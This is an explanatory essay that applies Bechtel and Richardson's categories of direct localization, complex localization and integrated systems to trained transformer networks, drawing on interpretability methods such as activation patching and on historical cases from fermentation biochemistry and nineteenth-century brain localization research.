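# Direct localization, complex localization and integrated systems: which category fits a trained neural network?

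## What are decomposition and localization, and what are the parts of a transformer?

Decomposition and localization are two strategies scientists use to explain how complex systems work. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or dividing what it does into smaller tasks. Localization means assigning a task to a part. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson traced both strategies through the history of biology and psychology in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). According to Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), scientists often begin by assigning a whole ability to a single part (direct localization). They then divide the ability among several parts (complex localization), and sometimes find that the parts regulate one another through feedback (an integrated system).

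Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now use the same strategies on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They try to identify the parts of a trained network and work out what each one does. We need terms from both the philosophy of science and machine learning to ask which of the three descriptions fits such a network.

### Mechanisms

Biologists seldom explain something by citing a law. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) report that a search of journal article titles found 302 containing both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none containing both "law" and "protein synthesis". They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization", and say that its coordinated working is responsible for one or more phenomena.

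Their example is the heart. The phenomenon, or the behaviour to be explained, is the pumping of blood. The parts include four chambers and four valves. The operations are what the parts do. Chambers contract and relax, and valves stop blood from flowing backwards. Organization covers how the parts are arranged in space and when they perform their operations. If the chambers contracted in the wrong order, they would still perform their operations, but the blood would not circulate properly.

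Organization separates a mechanism from an aggregate. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver count the concentration of a fluid as an aggregate property because it is a sum over particles and stays the same when the particles change places. Two stacked toothpicks, however, can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone.

Philosophers disagree about what else to require of a mechanism. Some definitions require it to behave regularly, and some require its parts to be separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports wide acceptance of a minimal definition that requires only parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. On that definition, a system can be a mechanism even if its parts are not cleanly separable.

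### Two kinds of decomposition, and the link between them

Structural decomposition divides a system into physical parts, while functional decomposition divides its task into component operations. Researchers in different fields often do the two separately, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen show with the living cell. In 1952 George Palade used an electron microscope to discover that the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, has an inner membrane with many folds. This was only a structural decomposition, because no one knew what the folds were for until several years later. A biochemist who lists the reactions that break down glucose, without yet knowing which enzyme drives each one, has only a functional decomposition.

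Localization matches the list of operations to the list of parts. Cell biologists in the mid-twentieth century divided cellular respiration, the process that extracts energy from food, into three main operations and located each in a part of the cell. Glycolysis happens in the fluid of the cell, the citric acid cycle in the inner space of the mitochondrion, and the last and most productive stage on the folds of its inner membrane.

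Linking a part to an operation is also evidence that both are real. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reserve the term "working parts" for pieces whose operations help explain something. Small cubes cut from a system would not qualify. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artifact of the staining. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to it and collect there in small packets. This linked the structure to an operation and ended serious doubts about its existence.

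A localization claim requires that one can study the components separately and understand, at least roughly, what each does by itself. In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski points out that the part that carries out a process need not be one continuous region, that it may serve other processes as well, and that the processing need not run in a straight line.

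### Why they are heuristics

Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localization heuristics, meaning shortcuts for searching among too many possibilities. They use chess as an example. A game of 60 moves with 30 legal choices at each move has about 10<sup>88</sup> possible courses, so a player has to ignore nearly all of them. A scientist facing an unexplained system has the same problem, but without a written set of rules to work from.

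A heuristic is efficient because it builds in assumptions about what the answer looks like. The same assumptions make it systematically biased, because it goes wrong where they are false. DENDRAL, an early artificial intelligence program, identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It was fast because it considered only structures that the rules of chemical bonding allow, but it was useless for anything except organic molecules.

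Decomposing a system means assuming that a small number of subordinate functions produce its behaviour and that these functions interact very little. Bechtel and Richardson use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much work this assumption saves. Suppose a population has ten genes with two variants each. If the genes pass from parent to offspring independently, about twenty quantities describe the population. If the genes are linked, one has to track all 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations of variants. Each further gene adds two quantities in the independent case and doubles the number in the linked case.

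Nobody can tell in advance whether the assumption holds, so researchers build a model on it and check how closely the model approximates the system. Bechtel and Richardson think researchers often learn more when the model fails than when it succeeds, because the errors point to interactions that the model left out.

### Near decomposability

The assumption has a more exact form, which comes from Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. In a fully decomposable system each component works independently and the whole is just the collection. In a nearly decomposable system the components do interact, but weakly. Simon gave two conditions:

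1. In the short run, each component behaves approximately independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each component depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through and whose inner walls are good but imperfect insulators. The rooms start at different temperatures. As Bechtel retells it in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, each room first settles to its own temperature, almost unaffected by its neighbours. Heat then leaks much more slowly between rooms until the whole building is equally warm. Facts about a single room are enough to predict its first stage. Predicting the second stage requires only the average temperature of each room, not where its warm and cold corners once were.

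Now suppose that the inner walls were thin sheets of metal. An architect would still count the same rooms, but the division into rooms would do little to help predict temperatures. A system with visible boundaries is therefore not necessarily nearly decomposable along them.

The property comes in degrees. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed measuring it by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems with that of interactions between them. Bechtel and Richardson read such a measure as an estimate of how wrong a model built by decomposition and localization is likely to be.

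Simon also argued that complex systems will tend to be nearly decomposable. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. An interruption comes about once in every 100 steps and makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. A watchmaker who must place all 1,000 pieces in one go finishes about 44 times in a million attempts, while one who first builds stable units of ten pieces completes a unit 90 percent of the time. Simon reasoned that evolution should likewise favour systems that grow out of stable subassemblies. Bechtel and Richardson accept only part of this argument, because parts that began as independent units can specialize and adapt to one another after they join. A system that started out decomposable may therefore not stay so.

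### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text and outputs a prediction of what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer in the usual design has two kinds of component:

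- **Attention heads** move information from some token positions to others. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them.
- **MLP neurons** work on each position separately. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network.) Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at its position, and that number sets how strongly the neuron's own fixed vector goes into the output.

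No component overwrites the vector at a position. Each one adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this way of describing the network standard in interpretability research. As *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains, every head and every neuron contributes a term of its own. For one token position the result is

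$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum (\text{outputs of heads}) + \sum (\text{outputs of MLP neurons})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

In the example, the prediction comes from the vector at the last position, where the token is "in". That vector initially contains no information about the Eiffel Tower. To output "Paris", the model has to move information about the tower from the earlier positions to the last one, and only attention heads carry information between positions. MLP neurons, either at the tower's position or at the last one, can add what the model has learned about the tower.

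Because the residual stream is a sum, one sort of structural decomposition is very easy. A researcher can list every head and neuron and read off exactly what each contributed, which no physiologist can do for the parts of a body. But the contributions are not independent, since what a component adds in layer 20 depends on the total from all the earlier layers. Researchers also can't tell from the list what any component is for. Nobody assigned tasks to the heads and neurons. Training started from random numbers and adjusted all of them together to improve the predictions, so Simon's argument about stable subassemblies does not obviously carry over.

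Researchers look for features and circuits inside the network. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this is a landmark in Paris". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the network computes as it runs), so the feature is present to the extent that the activation vector points that way. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons (superposition), so researchers often search for these directions with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task, such as the heads and neurons that produce "Paris" in response to "Eiffel Tower".

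### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. Nineteenth-century physiologists did this by cutting out parts of the brain. In a transformer, a researcher deletes one head's term from the sum, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as its average over many texts, and checks whether the logit for "Paris" falls.

Bechtel and Richardson warn against inferring a part's function directly from what goes wrong when it is damaged or removed. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Richard Gregory, removing a certain resistor makes a radio hum, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. One still has to find out what the part contributes when everything works normally.

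Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with the Eiffel Tower sentence and a partner, "The Colosseum is in". In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum sentence, whose answer is "Rome". In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as one head's output at the last position, with the saved value from the clean run. If the model's output shifts towards "Paris", that head's output carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

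A convenient measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, converts measurements of this general kind into the share of the behaviour that a patch restores. If A is the score in the clean run, B the score in the corrupted run and C the score in the patched run, that share is

$$\frac{C - B}{A - B}$$

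In a made-up example, if the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75 percent, of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

One can also patch in the opposite direction and put a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, a form of ablation, and call the original direction denoising. The two can give different answers, because denoising finds activations that restore a behaviour when patched in, while noising finds activations whose replacement breaks it. If two heads both carry the identity of the landmark to the last position, and either would be enough, then denoising either head restores "Paris", but noising only one changes nothing because the other still carries the identity. If the model needed both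 heads, noising either one would break the behaviour, and denoising only one would not restore it.

The choice of corrupted input matters too. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to it. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word instead, because the model then still receives ordinary text and behaves as it usually does. But a patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both of these sentences call for the name of a city, and the components that respond to this would have much the same activations in either run, so patching would not detect them.

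## What distinguishes direct localization, complex localization and integrated systems?

Bechtel and Richardson use two classifications that are easily confused. They classify systems as aggregative, component or integrated, according to how far a scientist can decompose them. They also classify the models that scientists build to explain systems, as direct localization, complex localization, integrated mechanism or emergent mechanism.

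"Integrated" can describe either a system or a model of it, and the two need not match. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner explained fermentation by a single enzyme. His model was a direct localization, but the system later turned out to be integrated. Asking which category fits a trained network therefore means asking both how much its parts depend on one another and what sort of model researchers have built of it.

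### Aggregative, component and integrated systems

The classification of systems is on pages 25 to 26 of the 2010 edition of the book. Baxendale (2018), in *Levels of Organisation in Scientific Practice*, describes aggregative systems as simply decomposable, component systems as nearly decomposable, and integrated systems as only minimally decomposable.

A heap of sand is aggregative because its structure is just a collection of grains. Wimsatt proposed four tests for aggregativity. One should be able to rearrange the parts, add or remove some, or take the system apart and reassemble it differently without changing the property in question except in amount. The parts should also neither help nor hinder one another. The mass of the heap passes all four tests, but Baxendale notes that natural systems rarely do.

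Wimsatt also warns that a system can look aggregative when it isn't. If a scientist studies only small changes, their effects may add up, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. A transformer fails the first test of aggregativity because moving a head to another layer would change what the head adds, but it can still look aggregative because its residual stream is a sum.

The parts of a component system interact only weakly, like the rooms in Simon's building. Bechtel and Richardson, quoted by Baxendale, write that these parts "operate primarily according to" their own intrinsic principles. In an integrated system, "systemic organization is significantly involved in determining constituent functions", so one can't fully work out what a part does without knowing how the rest of the system affects it.

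Baxendale treats the three kinds as points on a continuum and places a system closer to the integrated end when its parts affect one another through feedback, effects are out of proportion to their causes, and no single part is in control. A flock of birds has all of these features. Each bird responds to the flock's movement and contributes to it, and no bird directs the others. Disturbing one bird may make no difference, or it may have unexpected consequences. According to Baxendale, theorists don't usually consider any one of these features enough to make a system integrated.

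The biologist Richard Levins had earlier distinguished aggregate, composed and evolved systems, and Wimsatt builds on this distinction. An aggregate is a mere collection. A composed system, such as a radio, consists of parts that someone could make and test separately. In an evolved system, the parts have changed together, and it can be hard even to decide what they are. Wimsatt argues that such a system may need several complementary decompositions. Levins's terms roughly match Bechtel and Richardson's, but "composed" and "evolved" describe how a system came about, while "component" and "integrated" describe how much its parts depend on one another now. An engineer can design a machine full of feedback, which would be both composed and integrated. A trained network resembles an evolved system in its origin, because training changes all its parts together. That is a reason to suspect that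 the network is integrated, but researchers would still have to check.

### Four kinds of explanatory model

Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe a series of "choice-points" in research, where different decisions lead scientists to different kinds of model.

In a direct localization, the scientist assigns each of a system's abilities entirely to one component and assumes that the components work independently. The phrenologists did this with mental faculties and regions of the brain.

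In a complex localization, the scientist divides one ability into subtasks and assigns each subtask to a different component. The arrangement of the components matters because one may depend on another's output. Scientists usually try a chain first, the simplest arrangement.

In an integrated mechanism, each component still has a subtask, but later components also affect earlier ones, so none could keep working for long without the rest. Bechtel and Richardson reserve "emergent mechanism" for cases, such as connectionist networks, where a scientist explains a behaviour by the interactions of many simple units without assigning a recognizable subtask to any of them.

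*Discovering Complexity* (1993) covers direct localization in a part called "Emerging Mechanisms", complex localization and integrated mechanisms in "Elaborating Mechanisms", and the networks in "Emergent Mechanism". "Emerging" here describes explanations that are just starting to take shape and is unrelated to emergence in the sense of "Emergent Mechanism".

Research usually moves from direct localization to complex localization and then to integrated systems. Starting with the simplest model is practical because, as Ylikoski points out, a complicated hypothesis can fail in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which part was wrong. Research on fermentation followed this order, and Bechtel and Richardson use it as their main example of how a scientific field arrives at an integrated mechanism.

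### Fermentation as the work of one enzyme

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur and others argued that only living cells could do this. Then Buchner accidentally produced fermentation in juice extracted from yeast cells. In a translation on the website Researchclopedia, Buchner concludes that starting fermentation "does not require so complicated an apparatus as the living cell". He attributed fermentation to a dissolved substance, no doubt a protein, which he named zymase.

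This was progress, because Buchner had attributed an ability that seemed to belong to the whole living cell to something chemists could study in a flask. But nobody yet knew how sugar became alcohol. Ylikoski writes that after a successful direct localization, we know what produces an effect but not how, and the original question returns at a lower level. Chemists who had asked how yeast ferments sugar now had to ask how zymase does it.

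They soon found that zymase alone could not explain fermentation. Bechtel (1986), in *Building Interlevel Theories*, reports that fermentation in the juice slowed dramatically after a few minutes. Arthur Harden and William Young investigated why, and in 1906 they showed that zymase needed a coenzyme, a helper substance that survived heating. The juice also needed phosphate. Each time they added some, fermentation sped up for a while, and the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added. Neither result had an obvious explanation if a single enzyme simply turned sugar into alcohol.

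### Fermentation as a chain of reactions

Chemists next tried to divide fermentation into steps. They guessed which substances might form along the way and tested whether each one would ferment. To count as a genuine intermediate, a substance had to ferment as quickly as sugar.

Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed the most widely accepted scheme for how sugar becomes alcohol. Each molecule of sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, which becomes pyruvic acid. The pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide to become acetaldehyde, which becomes alcohol. This was a complex localization because it explained the overall change as a series of smaller changes that chemists could study separately. Neuberg and Kerb did include one connection between different steps, because an oxidation in one place requires a reduction in another. According to Bechtel, they did so only to balance the chemical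 equations and were not proposing that the cell organized its reactions in a special way.

The scheme lasted about twenty years but was wrong, partly because the rule for testing intermediates was misleading and chemists applied it unevenly. Harden and Young had found that the added phosphate ended up in hexosediphosphate, a six-carbon sugar with two phosphate groups. It fermented very slowly, so they concluded that it was a by-product. It is in fact an intermediate, and it fermented slowly because making the juice had destroyed some crucial enzymes. Methylglyoxal is not an intermediate, and living cells could not ferment it, but chemists attributed this to adding it artificially and still accepted it as one.

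Bechtel considers the rule reasonable in itself, but it fails when a system is more than a simple sequence of reactions. In such a system, a substance may not react because it lacks something that another part of the system normally supplies.

### Fermentation as an integrated system

The correction came largely from research on muscle, where sugar goes through nearly the same reactions but ends up as lactic acid. In the early 1930s Gustav Embden proposed that the intermediates carry phosphate. In his scheme, hexosediphosphate splits into two molecules of triosephosphate, a three-carbon sugar with one phosphate group.

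Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann found that the phosphate connects the breakdown of sugar to the production of ATP, which supplies energy to other processes in the cell. Meyerhof's group had also found that ATP was a critical component of Harden and Young's coenzyme. The pathway therefore both uses and makes a compound that had looked like an aid to a single enzyme.

Another substance, NAD<sup>+</sup>, links the steps in a similar way. It picks up hydrogen when triosephosphate is oxidized, becoming NADH, and gives the hydrogen up in the last reaction. The balance for one molecule of glucose in yeast is as follows, with a minus sign where a step uses a substance up and a plus sign where it makes or restores it.

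| Step | ATP | NAD<sup>+</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose becomes hexosediphosphate | −2 | 0 |
| Hexosediphosphate splits into two triosephosphates | 0 | 0 |
| Both triosephosphates lose hydrogen and gain a second phosphate | 0 | −2 |
| The products pass one phosphate each to ATP production | +2 | 0 |
| Later products pass on their remaining phosphate | +2 | 0 |
| Pyruvic acid becomes acetaldehyde and carbon dioxide | 0 | 0 |
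| Acetaldehyde becomes alcohol | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **0** |

This kind of bookkeeping led to one of the last discoveries about the pathway. In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle stored more energy per molecule of lactic acid than the one known ATP-producing reaction could account for. She inferred that there had to be a second one, and confirmed it with R. K. Pillai that year.

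The first reactions in the table use ATP that only later reactions produce, and triosephosphate cannot lose its hydrogen without NAD<sup>+</sup>, which the last reaction restores. If a poison blocks that last reaction, from acetaldehyde to alcohol, the cell's NAD<sup>+</sup> turns into NADH and stays that way. Unless the cell can restore NAD<sup>+</sup> another way, the oxidation of triosephosphate stops, and so do both ATP-producing steps, which come after it. The first reactions continue until the ATP runs out. A biochemist who saw only that triosephosphate was no longer being used might suspect the enzyme that oxidizes it, even though that enzyme is undamaged. If fermentation were a simple chain, all the steps before the blocked one would continue and acetaldehyde would pile up.

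The whole can also fail when no step is blocked. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, describes a mutant yeast. Because the pathway uses ATP to make more ATP, it has a positive feedback loop that could run out of control. In normal yeast, the product of the first reaction leads to a substance that inhibits the enzyme responsible for that reaction. The mutant lacks this inhibition, so its early reactions continue as long as there is ATP to use, and the yeast fails to grow even though it has plenty of glucose and the rest of the pathway is intact.

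Biochemists still tend to draw fermentation as a line from glucose to alcohol, with the reactions of NAD<sup>+</sup> to one side. Bechtel remarks that those side reactions often form cycles connecting different points on the line.

### How much localization survives integration?

Biochemists continued to assign reactions to enzymes under the integrated model. In the 1986 paper Bechtel argues that Embden and Meyerhof depended on three decades of work by people who had tried to isolate the separate reactions, and that neither approach would have been enough alone. But with the integrated model, biochemists could expect to learn less from one enzyme by itself. They can find out in a test tube which reaction it drives, but how fast it works in a cell depends on the concentrations of substances that other enzymes make and remove.

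Baxendale says that in an integrated system one can neither divide the function among components nor localize it in them. This seems too strong for fermentation, where each enzyme still has an identifiable task. It better describes what Bechtel and Richardson call an emergent mechanism. Fermentation suggests that it is more useful to call a mechanism integrated if its parts have identifiable subtasks but need one another to perform them, and emergent if its parts have no identifiable subtasks.

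White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, thinks that Bechtel and Richardson exaggerate the difficulties that feedback causes. On White's account, biochemists who study parts separately assume that each part follows the same causal laws inside the pathway as it does in isolation, not that the parts interact weakly. If every enzyme in a feedback loop responds to a given mixture of substances as it would in a test tube, a biochemist can measure the enzymes one at a time and calculate how the whole loop will behave, however strong the feedback is. The calculation can go wrong when an enzyme follows different laws inside the cell. White suspects that this happens often, and so is no more confident than Bechtel and Richardson that decomposition will work.

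The same system can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. After training, the weights of an attention head are fixed, so the head computes the same function of its inputs whatever the rest of the network is doing. A transformer therefore divides neatly into heads and neurons by White's standard, but it might not by Simon's, because the inputs to a late head depend on many earlier components. Interpretability researchers usually want more than White's standard requires, because one could know exactly what function each head computes and still not know what subtask, if any, it performs.

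### What scientists can do when a localization fails

A scientist who assigns a task to a part and finds that the part does not perform it has several options.

1. **Divide the task differently.** Embden kept the idea of a series of intermediates but replaced the ones that Neuberg and Kerb had proposed with compounds that carry phosphate.
2. **Divide it further.** When zymase could not account for fermentation, chemists looked for a series of smaller reactions.
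3. **Redescribe the phenomenon.** The parts may be doing something other than what the scientist set out to explain.
4. **Give up localization.** One can settle for describing how the system behaves, or try to explain the behaviour by interactions among simple components that have no subtasks of their own.

Bechtel and Richardson call redescription "reconstituting the phenomena". Early researchers on metabolism thought they were explaining how organisms produce heat. Biochemists recognized only after Lohmann discovered ATP in 1929 that metabolism converts the energy in food into a form other processes can use. This changed what they wanted to know about each part. A reaction that contributes little heat may be essential for making ATP.

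How a scientist describes the phenomenon also determines what counts as part of the mechanism. Ylikoski cites a suggestion by Robert Cummins and colleagues that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent systems, most of which play no part in building a conscious three-dimensional picture. If so, someone who assumed that they all played a part would get the localizations wrong, even though each system was easy to study separately.

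A scientist could excuse any failed localization by redescribing the part as having some other job. For metabolism, independent evidence supported the new description. Einar Lundsgaard, for example, poisoned frog muscles so that they could not form lactic acid and found that they still contracted, while a phosphate compound in them broke down. This was evidence against the accepted view that muscles get their energy directly from the formation of lactic acid.

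Ylikoski is reluctant to give up localization because, if a system had no modular organization, we could describe what it did but would have great difficulty understanding why. He recommends continuing to decompose, and says that failure means the researcher either divided the task wrongly or did not divide it far enough. But this diagnosis is correct only if the system is decomposable. If it is not, new divisions will keep failing, and to the researcher this may look much like ordinary slow progress. Biochemists took about forty years to get from zymase to a nearly complete pathway, and for about half that time most of them accepted the wrong chain of reactions. A few years of failed localizations would therefore be weak evidence that a system has no parts with tasks of their own.

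## How did localization claims fail in the study of the brain and the cell?

A localization claim can fail because the system has no parts with tasks of their own. It can also fail for more ordinary reasons, since scientists may assign the wrong task to a part, choose too large a part, or damage more than they meant to. Research on the brain and on how cells use oxygen includes examples of all of these.

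### Gall's faculties and Flourens's lesions

Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the mind consists of distinct faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. Levelt (2016) counts 27 of these faculties, including verbal memory, destructiveness and "amativeness", or sexual love. Gall collected cases in which brain damage had removed a faculty, and Levelt thinks Gall was probably the first to describe and localize the loss of speech that Paul Broca later made famous.

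Gall also compared people's characters with the shapes of their heads. According to Serendip Studio, this method assumed that the skull follows the shape of the brain beneath it, that abilities are innate and fixed, and that a stronger ability has a larger organ. The first and third assumptions were false.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested Gall's claims in the 1820s by cutting out parts of animals' brains. Gall had placed amativeness, or sexual desire, in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the two hemispheres. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* quotes Flourens's description of a young dog whose cerebellum he removed slice by slice. The dog kept its senses and its intelligence, but it staggered, fell back when it tried to advance, and turned left when it tried to turn right. Gall was right that the cerebellum has a special function,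 but that function is coordinating movement, not sexual desire.

Flourens got a different result from the hemispheres. As he removed larger slices from birds, they gradually lost all their senses and all voluntary movement together. He kept one pigeon alive without any cortex (the outer layer of the hemispheres) by force-feeding it, and it moved only when someone prodded it. *Phrenology examined* reports that he could cut a considerable slice from the front, back, top or side of the hemispheres without destroying an animal's intelligence. Further cuts gradually weakened it until it was gone. He concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole, and that "when one faculty disappears, all the faculties disappear."

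Gall replied that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once". This was a good objection, because Flourens had cut progressively deeper slices, and even a shallow slice probably damaged many areas. If the cortex did contain many small organs side by side, such cuts would weaken them all together, which is what Flourens saw. Flourens argued that small lesions should have removed some organs and spared others, but his lesions were the wrong shape to test this.

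Flourens also had an argument that did not depend on surgery. Gall proposed a faculty for every talent or inclination he noticed, and Flourens objected that such a faculty is only "the name of the fact". Even if Gall had correctly located an organ of destructiveness, we would know only where destructiveness comes from, not how it arises, just as chemists who knew that zymase fermented sugar did not know how it did so.

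Flourens's own theory has the same weakness. He divided the brain into four organs: the cerebellum for movement, a group of small midbrain structures for sight, the medulla oblongata for breathing, and the hemispheres for intelligence. He replaced Gall's many direct localizations of mental faculties with a single large one. He did this partly for philosophical reasons. He dedicated the book to Descartes, and he thought our awareness of being a single self was evidence against dividing the understanding into parts.

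### Broca's speech area and Wernicke's connected centres

Most scientists accepted Flourens's view until the 1860s. According to *The birth of localization theory* (2010), Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, Ernest Aubertin and Broca brought localization back by studying patients who had lost their speech.

Broca's most famous patient, Leborgne, died in 1861 soon after coming into Broca's care. UC San Diego's *Studying the brain 1. Lesion and stimulation studies* summarizes the case. Leborgne had been epileptic since his youth and lost articulate speech at about 30, but he still understood language and could do tasks that required intelligence. He could also whistle, according to UTHealth. After Leborgne died, Broca found massive damage to his brain. Broca argued that the damage had begun in one fold of the frontal lobe, and he assigned the ability to produce articulate speech to that region.

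In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with a different problem. They spoke fluently but did not understand what others said to them. A single speech centre could not easily explain both disorders, so Wernicke proposed two centres and a pathway between them. Wernicke, in *Recent Works on Aphasia*, explains the model through the way children learn to talk. One centre stores the remembered sounds of words, and the other, in Broca's region, stores the movements for saying them. A child who imitates a word uses the pathway from the first centre to the second. Damage should therefore have three different effects:

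| Damaged part | Understanding speech | Producing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sound centre | Lost | Fluent, but with wrong words |
| Movement centre | Intact | Lost |
| Pathway between them | Intact | Fluent, but with wrong words |

Wernicke called the last disorder conduction aphasia. Gall's list of organs alone would have given no reason to expect it, because neither centre is damaged. It is now one of the three most studied aphasias (language disorders caused by brain damage), along with Broca's and Wernicke's.

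In the first row, speech contains wrong words even though the movement centre is intact. To explain this, Wernicke supposed that when we name something, the concept activates the movement centre by two routes, one direct and one through the sound centre. Damage to the second route leaves speech fluent but less accurate. So speaking, which Broca had assigned to one region, also depends on the region we use to understand speech.

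Wernicke then followed Ludwig Lichtheim in adding a centre for concepts, and derived seven kinds of aphasia from the enlarged diagram. His similar diagram for reading and writing also gave seven disorders. One of these, the loss of only the ability to write spontaneously, required a direct pathway from the concept of a word to the centre for writing movements. Wernicke thought much of the evidence contradicted such a pathway, so he removed it from the diagram and listed the disorder as nonexistent. Because the model had distinct parts and connections, he could correct one without giving up the rest.

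Wernicke drew the concept of a bell as a single point on the diagram only for simplicity. He thought the concept combined memories of how bells sound, look and feel, stored in different parts of the cortex, so the point did not stand for one place in the brain. He thought scientists could localize elementary memories like these, but that higher mental processes depend on interactions among them.

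Sigmund Freud, then a neurologist, attacked the model in an 1891 work, later translated into English as *On Aphasia* (Freud, 1953). He argued that Wernicke's conduction aphasia does not follow from Wernicke's own diagram and that confusing words is not a sign of damage in any one place. Later research has also made the model look too simple. *The Psychologist* reports that many pathways support language, and that the areas involved extend through the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and into structures deep in the brain.

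Researchers also changed their minds about what Broca's region does. In the 1970s some described it as a centre for processing syntax, because they recognized that Broca's patients have some trouble with comprehension too. Researchers had little doubt that damage around this region impairs language, but they have found it much harder to determine what the region contributes when it is healthy.

### Goltz on symptoms and functions

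German physiologists had the same difficulty with animals. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made dogs' muscles contract by applying weak electric currents to small areas of the cortex. Hermann Munk later removed pieces of dogs' occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, and recorded which parts of their vision were impaired. Friedrich Goltz rejected their conclusions until his death in 1902. Gamboa argues in *Goltz against cerebral localization* that Goltz chose his crude methods deliberately, although historians have often treated him as a careless experimenter.

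Goltz drilled holes in dogs' skulls and washed out brain tissue with a jet of water. He knew that he could not remove the same tissue each time. He reasoned that if the brain contained separate centres, this irregular damage should destroy different centres in different dogs and cause different symptoms. But he reported similar symptoms across many dogs, including 51 in one publication. This is weaker evidence against separate centres than Goltz thought, because he drilled in roughly the same area in all 51 dogs, and a large enough hole could damage the same centres every time. Gall's objection to Flourens applies here too.

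Goltz's later experiments are harder to dismiss. He removed both occipital lobes from a dog and laid sheets of white paper on the floor. Healthy dogs walked across the paper, but this dog walked around it as if it were an obstacle. It also resisted moving when blindfolded. Goltz concluded that it could see but could not recognize what it saw. Another of his dogs lived for 18 months without either cerebral hemisphere.

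Goltz thought that an ability that survives an operation is much better evidence than one that disappears. If a dog can still see, the missing tissue cannot be the only tissue that supports sight. A dog that can't see may yet recover, and the operation may have disturbed some other area. In 1876 Goltz himself reported that dogs with damage to both hemispheres permanently lost the use of their front paws for tasks such as holding objects. Three years later he found that he had not watched them long enough to call the loss permanent.

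According to Gamboa, the localizers had direct evidence of localized symptoms but inferred localized functions. They assumed, without testing it, that if destroying an area removes an ability, that area normally performs it. By the same reasoning, a resistor would be a hum suppressor if removing it made a radio hum.

However, Goltz's reasoning does not rule out that a missing area had a role in the healthy animal. An ability that survives the loss of an area shows only that the area was not necessary for it, because another area may be able to do the same work. His dogs were evidence against theories that assigned each function exclusively to one small centre, but not evidence that the cortex has no specialized areas.

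Careful experimenters could also disagree about where a function was. David Ferrier found that monkeys became blind after damage to the angular gyrus, a region further forward than the occipital lobe, but not after damage to the occipital lobe itself. The UC San Diego lecture suggests that Ferrier probably cut through pathways beneath the angular gyrus and left much of the occipital lobe in place. Most other findings supported Munk, who placed vision in the occipital lobe, but researchers could explain Ferrier's result this way only after they had settled on Munk's view.

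### Lashley's search for the memory trace

The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades looking for the memory trace, the physical change in the brain that stores what an animal has learned. He trained rats to run mazes, removed parts of their cortex, and tested what they still remembered. He found no area whose removal erased the memory without affecting anything else.

According to Bechtel, Lashley accepted by 1950 that particular brain areas handle basic sensation and movement. But he held that memory and other processing beyond these basic functions depend on general "association areas". He thought these areas work by mass action, meaning that performance declines in proportion to how much tissue an animal loses. He also thought they have equipotentiality, meaning that one part of an area can do the work of any other.

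Mass action does not prove equipotentiality. Suppose that running a maze draws on ten specialized areas, such as those for sight, touch and smell, and that each area lost adds two errors, so removing any three adds six. A researcher who counted only errors would conclude that the amount of tissue matters and its location does not, even though none of the areas can do another's job. Distinguishing equipotentiality from specialization requires a test of something more specific than success in the maze, or a way to observe the areas while they are intact.

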